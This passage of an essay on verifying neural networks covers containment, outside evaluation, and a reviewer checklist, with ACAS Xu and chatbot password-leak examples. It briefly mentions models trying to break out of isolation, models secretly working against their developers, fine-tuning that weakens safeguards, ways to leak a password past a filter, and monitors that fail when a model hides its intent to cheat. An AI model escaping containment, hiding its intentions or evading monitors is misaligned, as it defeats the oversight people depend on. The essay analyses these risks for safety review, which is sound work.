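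Arguments about containment can carry over better because they depend less on the weights. If a training cluster has no connection to the internet, that limits every checkpoint, much as an output-constraint layer limits a network for every setting of its weights. The comparison holds only while the cluster stays isolated, and a stronger model may find a way out that a weaker one missed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models try to break out, and no longer relies on isolation alone. It also reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it is released to the public.

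Outsiders can now examine part of the argument. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give four organisations access to checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, but objects that this falls short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. The claims in its assessment include that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour and that models have not attempted it during internal use. Both claims can be checked and are worth checking, but the evidence for them comes from a finite number of trials, which Dijkstra said could reveal errors but never rule them out.

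### Five questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who hears that a network is correct by construction can ask the following questions in order, because a vague answer to an early one makes the later ones impossible to answer.

1. What is the property, and over which inputs? "Safe" and "robust" are not answers until someone has written down a precondition and a postcondition.
2. Is it a pointwise or an average requirement? Published figures often mix the two, as certified accuracy does by averaging pointwise proofs over a test set.
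3. Did someone prove it for the deployed weights and arithmetic? The proof may concern an earlier checkpoint, a translated copy or exact arithmetic.
4. Which later changes void the proof? Retraining usually does, and so may compressing the weights or changing the scale of an input.
5. What does the surrounding system assume? Someone has to show that the property is enough for the system's own requirement, and that the assumptions about sensors, users and other components are true.

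### An aircraft controller trained to a proved property

Lin and colleagues retrained ACAS Xu networks with ART, which lowers a proved bound over a whole region. For one of these networks, the property is that it must never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and closing. Verifiers encode this condition as distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, directions within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, almost exactly opposite headings, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the other aircraft.

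The proof covers a narrower region than the English sentence suggests, and an intruder at 2,000 feet is outside it. At those speeds the gap closes by about 1,940 feet every second, so the aircraft cross the 300-foot band in less than a sixth of a second. Bak and Tran assumed that the network gives new advice once a second, and at that rate most such encounters would pass through the region without the network giving advice there.

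The property holds at every point in the region. Training ended with the proof, so it is fair to call the network correct by construction for this one property.

The arithmetic needs a check because a drone's computer that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 runs a different network. A developer can train with a margin and then run a verifier on the exact file the drone will use. Even at the competition's full time limit, running all 186 ACAS Xu tests one after another would take only six hours, so the developer can repeat them after every change to the weights. A locally invariant domain could make some of these repetitions unnecessary, because every network inside it meets the domain's certified bound.

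The last answer is the weakest. The near-collisions that Bak and Tran found involved the original networks, and the retrained ones might not fail in the same way. But a reviewer still needs an argument that connects the property to the distance between the aircraft, and the ART proof doesn't include one. That argument would have to cover how the drone responds to the advice and what the intruder may do.

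### A language model trained to a written document

Now suppose a chatbot is trained with rewards based on a document about how it should behave, which forbids revealing a user's password. The permitted inputs are all possible conversations. The property is imprecise because it doesn't define what counts as revealing a password, and a chatbot could do so by spelling it backwards, translating it or confirming a guess. A developer could make the rule exact by forbidding any reply that contains the password as stored. A simple filter can enforce this rule whatever the weights are, but it would miss a password spelled backwards.

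The available evidence for the broader rule is an average over many conversations. Suppose testers hold 10,000 conversations, representing a random sample of real use, and find no leak. They can then be 95 percent confident that the model leaks in fewer than about 3 conversations in 10,000. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day could have up to 3,000 leaks daily. The calculation doesn't apply to a user who is trying to extract a password, because that user searches for conversations that fail.

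The tests also have to cover the version that users receive. A company may test one checkpoint and then release a later or compressed one, or change the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Each of these changes can alter the replies, and no theorem limits the effect, so the company needs new tests. It also needs them when a customer fine-tunes the model, since Yang and colleagues found that a few harmful examples can weaken a model's safeguards.

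A reviewer should therefore reject "correct by construction" as a description of the chatbot and ask for measured failure rates, the conditions of measurement, and the safeguards that limit the effects of a failure. These safeguards rest on assumptions about the model too. OpenAI notes that monitoring works better when a model states an intention to cheat in its reasoning. If further training makes the model state it less often, the monitor becomes less reliable even though its code is unchanged.
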